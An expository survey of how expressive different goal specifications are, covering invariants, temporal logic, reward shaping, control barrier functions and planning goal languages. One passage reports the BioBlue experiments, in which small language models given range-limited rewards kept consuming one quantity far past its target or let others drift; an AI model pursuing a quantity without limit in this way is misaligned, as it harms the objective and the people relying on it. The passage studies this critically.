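# How much different goal specifications can express, from invariants to temporal logic and multi-criteria objectives

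## What a goal specification is and what makes one more expressive than another

A goal specification is a statement, in some fixed notation, of what a planner, controller or learning agent should bring about. It can be a condition to maintain, a description of the states in which a task counts as finished, a formula of temporal logic (a logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually"), a function that gives the agent numerical rewards, or several numerical criteria with a rule for combining them. A goal language is a notation together with a rule for what each expression in it means. Some goals can be stated in one goal language but not in another. Researchers study these differences as expressiveness, or expressivity.

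The simplest goals are single propositions. The section *Agent Design Space* of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* distinguishes an achievement goal, which must be true in the final state (Sam has coffee), from a maintenance goal, which must be true in every state along the way (nobody gets hurt). A later section, *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, adds the transient goal, which must be true at some point in the plan. Richer preferences need more than these goals can express. A ranking can express that Sam prefers cappuccino to black coffee and black coffee to tea, but expressing how much extra mess Sam would accept for a given gain in taste requires magnitudes.

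Even an achievement goal applies only to plans that end, because it requires a proposition to be true in the final state. A robot that works round the clock has no final state.

### The basic vocabulary

A robot that carries parcels around an office building can illustrate the basic terms. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the robot being in corridor 2 with one parcel and 60% charge. An action is something the robot can do in a state, such as driving north. A run is a complete sequence of states and actions, finite or infinite, such as everything that happens between switching the robot on in the morning and switching it off at night. An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is true or false in each state, such as "the robot is at the charger". A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each situation, such as heading for the charger when charge is below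 20% and delivering parcels otherwise.

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds chance. It consists of states, actions and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. For example, a robot that drives north from the lobby might reach corridor 2 with probability 0.95 and get stuck at the door with probability 0.05, whatever happened earlier.

Papers also call a run a path, a trajectory or a trace, but these words are not always interchangeable. In *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives*, De Giacomo, Li and colleagues (2025) label each state with the set of atomic propositions true in it, and reserve "trace" for the sequence of those sets. Two different runs can then have the same trace, in which case no formula over the propositions distinguishes them. For example, a formula can refer to the stairwell only if there is a proposition for it.

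Policies also differ in what they can depend on. De Giacomo and colleagues allow policies to depend on the whole history, while many results about reward concern only stationary policies, which depend on the current state alone. In a corridor between rooms A and B, a stationary policy can choose a room at random, but it cannot strictly alternate between them, because the current state does not record which room the agent visited last.

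A Markov reward assigns a number to each step, and the number depends only on that step and not on earlier history: 7 for handing over a parcel, say, and 0 for anything else. The discounted return of a run adds these numbers up and gives later ones less weight:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

With γ = 0.9, the rewards 2, −1, 0, 4 (and nothing afterwards) give a discounted return of 2 − 0.9 + 0 + 2.916 = 4.016. Since a policy can lead to different runs by chance, researchers usually rank policies by their expected return.

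An invariant is a condition on single states that must hold in every state of a run, such as "the robot is not on the stairs". A requirement is a safety property, in a technical sense unrelated to danger, if every violation can be detected after finitely many steps. "Never hand over a parcel before checking a badge" is a safety property but not an invariant, because the state at handover is the same whether or not a check came first. If a designer adds a "badge checked" flag to the state, an invariant is enough. Comparisons between goal languages therefore have to hold the environment fixed, since a richer state can make up for a less expressive language.

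A liveness property is a requirement that no finite beginning of a run can rule out. "Eventually deliver the parcel" is one, because a robot that has not yet delivered the parcel may still do so later. Adding a deadline, as in "deliver within ten minutes", makes it a safety property, because once ten minutes pass without a delivery, nothing later in the run can satisfy the requirement. "Visit room A exactly once" is neither, but it combines "at most once", a safety property, with "at least once", a liveness property. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in 1985 that every property of runs is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

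### Form and meaning

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, borrow the distinction between form and meaning from linguistics. An active sentence and its passive counterpart differ in form but describe the same event. Goals likewise have a form, which is the number or formula somebody writes down, and a meaning, which in their main example is a preference among policies. They argue that a reward of 7 means nothing until somebody ties it to such a preference.

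For example, suppose one designer gives the robot a reward of 7 for each delivery and 0 for every other step, another gives 70 and 0, and a third gives 10 and 3. If runs never end, all three reward schemes rank the robot's policies identically, because multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every return by ten, and adding 3 to every step adds the same 3/(1 − γ) to every return. If the robot can end a run early by switching itself off, adding 3 per step can change the ranking, because the robot receives the extra reward only while it stays on.

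Abel and Ho trace the point to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose theorem on rational choice determines a utility function only up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant. The rewards alone don't determine the preference, because someone also has to choose how to add them up. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the reward sequence 2, −1, 0, 4 totals 4.016 and is preferred to 3, 0, 0, 0, which totals 3. The preference reverses at γ = 0.5, because the first sequence then totals 2 while the second still totals 3.

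Once the meaning is a policy ordering (a ranking of all policies from worse to better, with ties allowed), one can work out which changes of form are harmless. Potential-based shaping is the best-known case. A designer picks any function Φ of the state and replaces the reward R by

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a run, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the first state, so the value of every policy shifts by the same amount. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that shaping therefore preserves the ordering of all policies, not just which one is best. Abel and Ho give the example of a marathon runner who rewards herself for beating yesterday's time. Her best plan is to slow down and speed up again forever, unless she also penalises getting slower, as the −Φ(s) term does.

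For a fixed environment and discount factor, two reward functions give the same policy ordering if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and moving reward among the possible outcomes of an action without changing its expected reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates this result from earlier work by Skalse and Abate. The extra 3 per step is a case of potential shaping in which the potential Φ is the same in every state.

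### Expressiveness as inclusion

With form and meaning apart, expressiveness has a clean definition. One goal language is at least as expressive as another if it has a statement for every goal that the other can state, in every environment. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, write this for policy orderings. Let Ord_X(E) be the set of policy orderings that language X can produce in environment E. Then

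$$X \succeq Y \iff \mathrm{Ord}_X(E) \supseteq \mathrm{Ord}_Y(E) \ \text{ for every environment } E.$$

A single ordering in a single environment is enough to refute such a claim. Two languages can also each express something the other can't, in which case neither is more expressive. Subramani and colleagues found this repeatedly when they compared seventeen languages pair by pair.

The definition lets the designer write a different specification for each environment, so a language can satisfy it even if a reward function that works in one building is useless in the next. The inclusion therefore doesn't guarantee that a single specification will work in many buildings.

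Whether one goal specification is more expressive than another also depends on what counts as a goal, which could be a set of acceptable final states, a set of acceptable runs, a single best policy, or a complete ordering of policies. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob. This setup separates the task Alice has in mind from the question of whether a reward function can convey it.

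Abel and colleagues use a small grid world to show why naming the best policy may not be enough. The grid has one wall, one square on fire and one goal square. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" picks out the best behaviour, but it does not distinguish walking into the fire from standing at the start forever, because both are suboptimal. Alice presumably cares which of these Bob does while he is still learning. Abel and colleagues therefore study richer kinds of task, which specify a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of runs of a fixed length. With an ordering of runs, Alice can ask Bob to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a halfway point in under twenty.

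Whether Markov reward can express every goal depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is a single deterministic stationary policy that should come out best, Markov reward can always express it. The reward is 1 whenever the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise, so no other policy gets as much reward unless it behaves identically in every state the agent reaches. If a goal is instead an ordering of policies, Markov reward can't always express it. Abel and colleagues found orderings that no Markov reward produces. The reward hypothesis, the claim that maximising summed reward captures all goals, is therefore neither true nor false until someone specifies which of these a goal is.

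Subramani and colleagues choose policy orderings because training often fails to reach the best policy, and a specification that ranks the mediocre policies correctly still pushes the agent toward better ones. This is a good argument for learning agents, but it is much weaker for a planner that computes an exact solution, where specifying a set of runs or final states may be enough.

### Length and cost

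Inclusion does not account for how short the statement of a goal can be in a given language, which is called succinctness.

A goal for a control panel with *n* switches and a lamp might require the lamp to match its starting state whenever all the switches are in their starting positions. In a temporal logic with operators for the past, a formula of length proportional to *n* can express this by comparing each switch now with the same switch at the first moment. With future operators only, the obvious formula has a separate clause for every possible starting position of the switches, which means 1,024 clauses for ten switches and more than a million for twenty. MPRI's *Introduction to Verification* (2012), a set of exercises for a Paris master's course, includes an exercise to prove that every future-only formula for this goal grows exponentially. Both versions of the logic can express the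 goal, but the future-only formula soon becomes too long to be practical as switches are added.

On finite runs, a logic with only future operators and a logic with only past operators can state exactly the same goals. *LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues, 2023) proves that some of these goals are exponentially shorter to state with future operators, and others with past operators.

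Specification languages that can express the same requirements may still differ in how long it takes to compute a policy. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) introduces two logics that can state the same requirements on infinite runs as linear temporal logic (LTL), the standard logic for single runs. The paper also analyzes the worst-case time for synthesis, which means computing a policy that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does. This time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula for LTL, but only singly exponentially for PPLTL+, which builds its formulas from past operators.

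PPLTL+ takes less computation than LTL because of how formulas are turned into deterministic automata, finite machines that read a run step by step. A past-only formula needs at most exponentially many states, while a formula with future operators can need doubly exponentially many. Formula length alone does not explain the difference, since some goals need exponentially longer formulas in PPLTL+ and others need exponentially longer ones in LTL.

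Computational complexity also depends on the problem. LTLf+, the counterpart logic with future operators, has the same complexity as LTL for synthesis but a higher complexity for checking whether a given system satisfies a formula.

Abel and Ho also separate expressiveness from computational convenience, giving each its own column in a table of goal languages. Markov reward allows dynamic programming, which computes the value of a state from the values of its successors. Lexicographic preferences, where a second criterion only breaks ties in the first, can express more but lose that convenience. The table is a rough guide, however, because it lists temporal logic as more expressive than Markov reward, while under the inclusion definition neither includes the other.

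### Seven requirements on a delivery robot

The office building's manager could plausibly want all of the following from the parcel robot. They are in ordinary English, with no goal language chosen yet.

- R1: Never enter the stairwell.
- R2: Finish with every parcel on the ground floor, however many there are. The same statement should serve for three parcels and for three hundred.
- R3: Keep visiting rooms A and B, and recharge after every low-battery warning. No visit is ever the last one.
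- R4: Always be able to get back to the charger. The robot need not go there, but a way back has to stay open.
- R5: Keep 0.5 m from people, and report the margin. The manager wants to know whether the robot passed at 0.51 m or at 2 m.
- R6: Use the same corridor on every trip, whichever it is. Either corridor will do, so long as the robot does not switch between them.
- R7: Be fast and frugal, with at most 5% of deliveries late. Speed costs energy, and the manager has not said how much energy a saved minute is worth.

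## An invariant: a car that keeps its distance

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at the speed its driver chose, but slows it down behind slower traffic. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use it to show how a controller can enforce an invariant. They take the safe distance from a rule of thumb: the gap in metres should be at least half the speedometer reading in kilometres per hour. Half the speedometer reading is 1.8 times the speed in metres per second, so for a gap of D metres and a speed of v metres per second,

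$$h = D - 1.8\,v,$$

and the invariant is h ≥ 0. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) the smallest permissible gap is 36 m. A car that follows at 40 m has h = 4.

### Why it is not enough that the condition holds now

Suppose the same car is travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m from the end of a stationary queue. The invariant holds, since h is still 4. Ames and colleagues limit braking to a quarter of gravitational acceleration (2.45 m/s²) for passenger comfort. At that limit, the car needs about 82 m to stop. Even if it starts braking that hard immediately, h falls below zero after about a quarter of a second.

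A designer therefore needs a smaller set of states, one that the car can stay inside. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) gives the standard definition. Let X be the set of states that satisfy the condition. A subset C of X is controlled invariant if, for every state x in C, there is an action u such that the next state is in C again, whatever disturbance d occurs:

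$$\forall x \in C \;\; \exists u \;\; \forall d: \; f(x,u,d) \in C.$$

For the car, the disturbance is whatever the driver in front does. The union of two controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant, because in each state the agent can still take the action that worked in the original set. A single largest controlled invariant set therefore exists, and it contains exactly the states from which the agent can maintain the condition forever.

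### Finding the largest maintainable set

When there are finitely many states, a simple procedure finds this set. It starts with all the states that satisfy the condition, deletes every state from which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state, and repeats this until there is nothing left to delete.

R1, "never enter the stairwell", is the invariant "the robot is not in the stairwell". Temporal logic expresses it by putting "always" in front of that condition. Suppose one corner of the office building has five places. A ramp leads from the corridor down to a landing with a polished floor, and a robot on the landing slides into the stairwell.

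| Place | Where the robot can go next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lobby | Lobby or corridor, as it chooses | Stays |
| Corridor | Lobby or ramp, as it chooses | Stays |
| Ramp | Ramp or landing, depending on whether the brakes hold | Drops out in round 2 |
| Landing | Stairwell | Drops out in round 1 |
| Stairwell | – | Violates R1 |

The landing satisfies R1 but drops out in round 1 because its only exit leads to the stairwell. The ramp stays in the set until round 2, when the landing is no longer available. The brakes might hold, but the definition requires an action that works whatever happens. Nothing changes in round 3, so the largest maintainable set is the lobby and the corridor. To satisfy R1, the robot has to avoid the ramp, even though the ramp does not appear in R1.

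Every round except the last deletes at least one state, so there can be at most one more round than there are states. Under the resulting policy, the robot may take any action in each state that is certain to keep it in the set, and it doesn't need to remember how it reached that state.

A car's speed and distance vary continuously, so it has infinitely many states, and the procedure may go on deleting states forever. *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (2016) notes that this happens even for linear systems, the simplest kind. One way around this is to divide the states into a finite number of cells and delete cells instead.

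### The barrier condition

Ames and colleagues avoid this computation. They start from a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge, and limit how fast it may fall:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

If every state in the set has an available action that satisfies this inequality, h is a control barrier function. The inequality implies that h never drops below h(0)e^(−αt), so h stays positive if it starts positive. The car may close the gap quickly when it is far from the edge of the set, but h cannot decrease at the edge, where h = 0. Ames and colleagues allow any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero in place of αh. They also treat a second type of barrier function, which grows to infinity at the edge.

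Take the car at 20 m/s with a gap of 40 m, a lead car at 16 m/s and α = 0.5. The gap changes at 16 − 20 = −4 m/s. If the car's acceleration is a, then 1.8v changes at 1.8a, and the condition becomes

$$-4 - 1.8\,a \ge -0.5 \times 4, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a \le -\tfrac{2}{1.8} \approx -1.11 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

The car must brake at 1.11 m/s² or more. Some earlier methods never let h decrease, even well inside the safe set. Here, that would require braking at 2.22 m/s². With α = 1, the car would not have to brake yet, but it could not accelerate. The choice of α affects how early the car brakes, but not which invariant it maintains.

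### A filter on the planned action

The barrier condition doesn't determine what the car should do, since any acceleration of −1.11 m/s² or less satisfies it. Engineers therefore often use it as a filter on some other controller. If that controller plans an acceleration a_plan, the filter solves

$$\min_a \; (a - a_{\text{plan}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a \le -1.11.$$

The controller leaves a plan to brake at 2 m/s² unchanged, but replaces a plan to accelerate at 0.5 m/s² with braking at 1.11 m/s². It finds the adjusted plan by solving a quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic cost under linear constraints. Computers solve small quadratic programs very quickly. Ames and colleagues report that controllers of this form have run at 200 to 1,000 updates a second on a walking robot and on model cars.

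Their cruise controller includes the desired speed in the same program. The distance rule is a hard constraint, while approaching the desired speed at a set rate is a soft constraint that the program may violate with a penalty. In their simulation, the car starts at 18 m/s, 150 m behind a lead car at 10 m/s, and its desired speed is 22 m/s. It reaches 22 m/s while the gap is large, then slows to the lead car's speed. The distance rule holds throughout, but the car accelerates and brakes harder than the comfort limit of 0.25 g because this first version doesn't limit the force at the wheels.

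### Limited brakes

Adding the force limit can leave the program without a solution. At h = 0, the car must reduce 1.8v at least as fast as the gap shrinks. Maximum braking, 2.45 m/s², can offset a closing speed of up to 1.8 × 2.45 ≈ 4.4 m/s. If the car is closing faster than that, no permitted action satisfies the barrier condition.

The remedy is to replace h with a function that takes the braking distance into account. Ames and colleagues assume that the lead car brakes as hard as it can and that the following car responds at once with its own maximum braking. They then work out the smallest initial gap for which the distance rule holds all the way to standstill. They give an exact formula for a model without drag, which errs on the safe side because drag helps the car to slow down, and a simpler formula that demands a larger gap. For a car at 20 m/s, with both cars able to brake at up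 to 0.25 g, the formulas give these minimum gaps:

| Speed of the lead car | Half the speedometer | Exact formula | Simpler formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 m/s | 36 m | 36 m | 65 m |
| 10 m/s | 36 m | 65 m | 97 m |
| 0 m/s | 36 m | 86 m | 118 m |

At a lead speed of 16 m/s, the closing speed is only 4 m/s and the original rule is enough. Behind a stationary queue, the car needs more than twice the distance. With the new functions, the simulated car brakes earlier and keeps to both the distance rule and the force limit. The guarantee still depends on the assumptions, since a lead car that brakes at 0.6 g can force the following car out of the safe set.

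The same correction works for lane keeping, the paper's other example. The car must stay within 0.9 m of the centre of its lane and accelerate sideways at no more than 0.3 g. A car drifting outward at 1 m/s needs 17 cm to stop drifting, so the corrected function leaves it 17 cm less room. Both corrections use formulas specific to these problems. Ames and colleagues leave open how to find such functions for control systems in general.

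### Safety properties as invariants with memory

Adding a "badge checked" flag to the state turned "never hand over a parcel before checking a badge" into an invariant. Every safety property can be turned into an invariant by adding a record of everything that has happened so far to the state. We call a state bad if no continuation of its record could satisfy the property. Every violation of a safety property shows up after finitely many steps, so a run satisfies the property exactly when it maintains the invariant "the state is not bad".

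A full record grows without limit, but a short summary is often enough. For "never make more than three deliveries between two charges", the robot needs a counter with the values 0 to 3 and one bad value, so a model of the building with 200 positions grows to 1,000 states. The deletion procedure runs on this larger graph, and the resulting policy can depend on both the counter and the position. But "never hand over more parcels than you have collected" requires a counter without an upper limit, unless something else limits how many parcels the robot can hold.

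### What an invariant cannot demand

A parked car satisfies the distance rule as long as nothing comes too close to it. An invariant applies to each state separately, so if a run satisfies it, a run that stays forever in any one of those states does too. An invariant therefore cannot require the car to leave a state it is allowed to enter.

R3 requires the robot to keep visiting rooms A and B. An invariant that permits this must permit being in room A, so it also permits staying there forever. Adding memory doesn't help, because a robot that has neglected room B for a year can still start visiting it regularly, so no record of its past is enough to violate R3. Adding a deadline would make the requirement a safety property. For example, "visit each room at least once an hour" is an invariant on a state that includes two clocks. But this is stricter than R3, and someone has to choose the time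 limit. R7's limit of 5% late deliveries isn't an invariant either, because it concerns an average and no single late delivery violates it.

Pairing the invariant with a second objective, as the cruise controller does, gives the agent a reason to move but doesn't guarantee that it will achieve that objective. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) points out that the filter can even cause a standstill. An asymptotically stable equilibrium is a state where the system comes to rest and to which it returns from nearby states. For example, a robot that heads straight for a target behind a long wall can come to rest against the wall. The filter removes the part of the motion that points into the wall. At the point on the wall closest to the target, that is all of the motion, so the robot stays there safely but never reaches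 the target.

### Maintenance goals in agent programming

Many systems for belief-desire-intention (BDI) programming support maintenance goals. In BDI programming, a developer writes a library of plans, and the agent chooses among them at run time based on its goals and its beliefs about the world. For an achievement goal such as being at location A, the library contains plans that get the agent there.

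In *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals*, Yao, Alechina and Logan treat invariants differently. An invariant only restricts which other plans the agent may choose and how it may carry them out; it has no plan of its own. Their example is "travel to location A while not exceeding a gradient of 5%". An older BDI system accepted such goals, but its developers had to write the code that upheld the invariant. The new method lets the agent take the invariant into account when it schedules its plans. The agent receives the utility of an achievement goal as soon as it achieves it, but receives the utility of an invariant only in the last state of the run, because the agent could still violate the invariant until then. If a rover has to reach a cell without falling into a hole, a fall ends the attempt and carries an infinite penalty, since a finite one would turn the invariant into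 a preference.

A year earlier, the same three researchers and two others had included plans in maintenance goals. *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) defines such a goal as a name, a condition, a set of plans that restore the condition, and a time after which the agent drops the goal. A reactive agent uses these plans once the condition is false, and a proactive agent uses them when it predicts that the condition will become false.

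Wu and colleagues tested both kinds on a simulated Mars rover. The rover visits random places on a 20-by-20 grid. Its battery holds 40 units, each move uses one unit, and the only charger is in the centre. The reactive rover has to keep its charge above 20, about the number of moves from the farthest corner to the charger. The proactive rover has to keep its charge above the number of moves it currently needs to reach the charger. This threshold depends on the rover's position, much as the corrected following distance depends on the speed of the lead car. Over 100 runs for each setting, with up to 15 places to visit, the rovers reached all the places under every method, and the proactive rovers used less power than the reactive ones.

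The reactive version is no longer an invariant, because it allows the charge to fall to 20 as long as the rover restores it afterwards. Restoring the charge is a liveness requirement, like the recharging in R3. Without achievement goals, an agent of either kind behaves like the parked car. Wu and colleagues note that the agent waits if no condition is violated and it has nothing else to achieve.

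### Keeping a quantity in a range

Many maintenance goals have both a lower and an upper limit. For example, a battery may last longer if its charge stays between 20% and 80%, which is the invariant 20 ≤ charge ≤ 80. A robot with this goal can do other things while its charge is in this range, whereas a robot that maximises its charge would never leave the charger. Biologists use the term homeostasis for regulating quantities such as body temperature within a range. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, stress that too much of such a quantity harms the objective the agent is pursuing, not only its other objectives.

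A Markov reward can express a range goal by being highest inside the range and falling with distance from it on either side. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models act on such a reward. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini and ran ten trials of 100 steps for each task. In the simplest range task, the model controls one internal quantity with a target value. At each step it reads the current level and decides how many potatoes to eat from an unlimited supply. The level then changes by that amount plus a random disturbance, and the model receives its reward as text. The reward does not penalize small deviations from the target.

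Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity but failed repeatedly with two, usually after a period of managing well. In some trials they kept increasing one quantity far beyond its target, and one model consumed more at each step than at the step before. In other trials a model stopped correcting one of the quantities and let it drift, and once it neglected both. The two quantities were independent and the resources unlimited, so the models did not have to sacrifice one for the other.

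A separate task had no upper limits. The models could harvest up to ten units per step, divided between two resources, and each additional unit of a resource brought less reward than the last. They often harvested only one of the two. Adding a sentence recommending balance to the prompt improved the results considerably but did not prevent every failure.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that the models drift towards maximising a single quantity without limit. The experiments are weak evidence for this explanation. The paper shows excerpts from failed trials but gives no overall failure rates. Pihlakas and colleagues point out that averages would have hidden some of the failures, because the failures began at different steps and affected different quantities, but a count of failed trials would have avoided this problem. The researchers also suggest that a model may be copying its own recent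 actions, which could produce the same runaway consumption without any tendency to maximise. Both models were small and dated from 2024, so we can infer little about current models from the results.

Whatever the cause, the goal language was not at fault. The rewards penalised excess as well as shortage, and the models still overshot.

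## A planning problem: listing goal states or describing them

An invariant constrains every state of a run, while the goal of a classical planning problem constrains only the last one. A planning problem of this kind consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. A plan is a finite sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state that satisfies the goal. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) introduced a way of writing actions that most planning languages still use. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

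Suppose a building has two floors, a lift, a robot and three parcels, A, B and C. Five yes-or-no facts describe each state: whether each parcel is on the ground floor, whether the robot is, and whether the lift door is open. This gives 2⁵ = 32 states. The action "take parcel A down" requires A and the robot to be upstairs and the lift door to be open, and it moves A and the robot to the ground floor. The goal is to have all three parcels on the ground floor.

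### Four ways to state the goal

A goal that specifies one complete target state, with a value for each of the five facts, is too strict. If the target state has the lift door closed, a plan that delivers every parcel but leaves the door open fails.

A list of target states avoids the problem. All three parcels are downstairs in four states, one for each combination of robot position and lift door position, and the designer lists all four.

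A conjunction of facts is shorter: "A is on the ground floor and B is on the ground floor and C is on the ground floor". It doesn't mention the robot or the door, so all four states satisfy it. The original STRIPS planner accepted richer goals, such as "some box is at place b", but planning researchers now use the name STRIPS for a simpler language whose goals are conjunctions.

Conjunctions can't express "exactly one of A and B is on the ground floor". Such a goal has to accept a state with only A downstairs and a state with only B downstairs. A conjunction that accepts both can't specify where either parcel is, because each parcel is in a different place in the two states. It therefore also accepts states with both parcels downstairs, or neither.

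A formula with "or" and "not" can express this goal. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which planning competitions use, has these connectives as well as the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists".

| Form of the goal | All three parcels downstairs | Exactly one of A and B downstairs | Number of different goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One complete state | Not expressible | Not expressible | 32 |
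| List of states | 4 states | 16 states | 2³² (about 4.3 billion) |
| Conjunction | 3 facts | Not expressible | 3⁵ = 243 |
| Formula | 3 facts | (A or B) and not (A and B) | 2³² |

The figure for conjunctions assumes that they may contain negated facts, so a conjunction can require each fact to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out.

### Most goals have no short description

With n yes-or-no facts there are 2ⁿ states. A goal can include or exclude each of them, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of goal states. For ten facts, that number has 309 digits.

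No language can give all these sets short descriptions. A computer stores a description as a string of bits, and fewer than 2ᵏ strings are shorter than k bits. Since each string describes at most one set, strings shorter than 2ⁿ − 10 bits can describe fewer than one set in 1,024. For n = 20, more than 99.9% of all goal sets need at least 1,048,566 bits, or about 131 kilobytes. A plain table with one bit for each state needs 1,048,576 bits, so even the best language saves at most ten bits on almost all goal sets.

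People's goals tend to follow regular patterns, so they are not a random sample of these sets. For example, the goal of having all parcels downstairs has a short English description because it follows such a pattern. The practical question is which patterns a goal language can express briefly.

### An odd number of switches

Suppose a control panel has 20 switches, and the goal is to have an odd number of them on. Exactly half of the states, 2¹⁹ = 524,288, satisfy this goal.

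Writing the goal as an "or" of conjunctions doesn't make it shorter than the list. If a conjunction left out one switch, it would accept pairs of states that differ only in that switch. One state in each pair has an even number of switches on, so the conjunction would accept a wrong state. Each conjunction must therefore include all 20 switches, so it covers only one state. For n switches, the formula needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ conjunctions.

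The exclusive-or connective ⊕ is true when exactly one of its two sides is true. With it, the goal is

$$s_1 \oplus s_2 \oplus \dots \oplus s_{20},$$

which mentions each switch once. Its length is proportional to n.

The exponential length comes from the flat form, and nesting avoids it even without a special connective. A designer can replace x ⊕ y with "(x and not y) or (not x and y)". Repeatedly splitting the switches in half then gives a nested formula that uses only "and", "or" and "not" and mentions switches 448 times. The number of mentions grows roughly as n².

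Darwiche and Marquis (2002), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, compare more than a dozen ways of writing logical formulas, including lists of states. In their definition, a language L₁ is at least as succinct as L₂ if there is a polynomial p such that every sentence α of L₂ has an equivalent sentence β in L₁ with

$$|\beta| \le p(|\alpha|).$$

Only the length of β matters, not how long it takes to find it.

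One of the forms compared is the ordered decision diagram, a flow chart that reads the facts in a fixed order. For the odd-number goal, the chart only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even, so 39 decision points are enough for 20 switches. The order can greatly affect the chart's size. Suppose each of ten lamps has to match its own switch. A chart that reads each switch together with its lamp needs 30 decision points, while one that reads all the switches first needs more than a thousand, because it has to distinguish all 1,024 combinations of switch positions until it reaches the lamps.

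Lists of states are among the least succinct forms. The list for "at least one of the 20 switches is on" has 1,048,575 states. But lists make it easier to answer questions about a goal. Darwiche and Marquis consider eight questions about a formula, such as whether any state satisfies it, how many states do, and whether another formula means the same. A computer can answer all eight quickly for a list, but for unrestricted formulas it can answer none of them quickly in general unless P = NP (every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve). A designer can therefore write a long formula that no state satisfies and not notice, whereas an empty list is obvious. Checking whether a given state satisfies a formula is still quick, and a planner needs only that check to recognise that it has reached the goal.

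A designer can also shorten the goal by adding to the state a fact, "odd", that changes whenever the agent flips a switch. The goal is then just "odd". In basic STRIPS this takes four actions per switch instead of two, because turning a switch on or off makes "odd" true if it was false and false if it was true.

### When the number of parcels is unknown

On a fixed set of facts, a list of goal states can express every goal that a formula can, and the formula's only advantage is that it is shorter. A list can't express R2 (every parcel on the ground floor), because one statement has to cover any number of parcels.

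Any finite list of goal states has a maximum number of parcels among its states. If the building receives one more than that, none of its states is on the list, so every plan fails. The conjunction for A, B and C is instead too permissive. If a fourth parcel arrives, a plan can satisfy the conjunction and still leave that parcel upstairs.

A quantified formula works for any number:

$$\forall p\,\bigl(\mathrm{parcel}(p) \rightarrow \mathrm{ground}(p)\bigr).$$

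For 300 parcels, a planner can expand the quantified goal into a conjunction of 300 facts, so a conjunction can express the same goal in any one building. Under the inclusion definition of expressiveness, which allows a different specification for each environment, the list is as expressive as the formula. However, the list fails R2, which requires the same statement in every environment.

No single formula built from "and", "or", "not" and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists" can express "an odd number of switches is on" for every possible number of switches. If the switches have no numbering, a formula with k nested quantifiers can refer to only k switches at a time. When enough switches are off, it has the same truth value whether k or k + 1 switches are on. A formula can express the goal for a known number of switches, but a different number requires a different formula.

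### Translating one planning language into another

A weaker planning language can sometimes make up for missing connectives with extra facts and actions, as with the fact "odd". Nebel (2000), in *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms*, examines what this costs. He starts with basic STRIPS, whose preconditions are conjunctions of facts, and considers several additions:

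- Preconditions may contain negated facts, or be arbitrary formulas.
- Actions may have conditional effects, such as "if switch 7 is on, lamp 7 turns on".
- The description of the initial state may leave some facts open.

Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for all the resulting languages, so worst-case complexity doesn't distinguish them. Nebel instead asks whether one can translate a planning domain from one language into another without making the domain or its plans much longer. The translator may take unlimited time, but its output may be only polynomially larger than the original. It also has to translate the actions without seeing the initial state or the goal. Otherwise, it could solve the problem itself and output a trivial problem with the same answer, and all the languages would count as equally expressive.

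| Addition to basic STRIPS | Plans after translation into basic STRIPS |
|---|---|
| Negated facts, incomplete state descriptions, or both | No longer, apart from a constant number of steps |
| Conditional effects | Longer by more than a constant factor, but only polynomially |
| Arbitrary formulas in preconditions | Longer by more than a constant factor, but only polynomially |
| Arbitrary formulas with incomplete state descriptions | No translation, even with polynomially longer plans |

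Negated facts are easy to remove. The translator adds a second fact for each one, such as "upstairs" for "not on the ground floor", and changes every action so that exactly one of the two is true.

Conditional effects are harder, because one action can do many things at once. Suppose a single action sets each of 20 lamps to match its switch. With conditional effects, this one-step plan works for all 1,048,576 combinations of switch positions. Without them, a plan always sets the same lamps in the same way, so if all the lamps start off, each lamp pattern needs its own plan. The number of plans with a fixed number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of actions, so covering every pattern with such plans requires a number of actions exponential in the number of lamps. The agent can set the lamps one at a time, with one action for each lamp, but this can take 20 steps instead of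 one.

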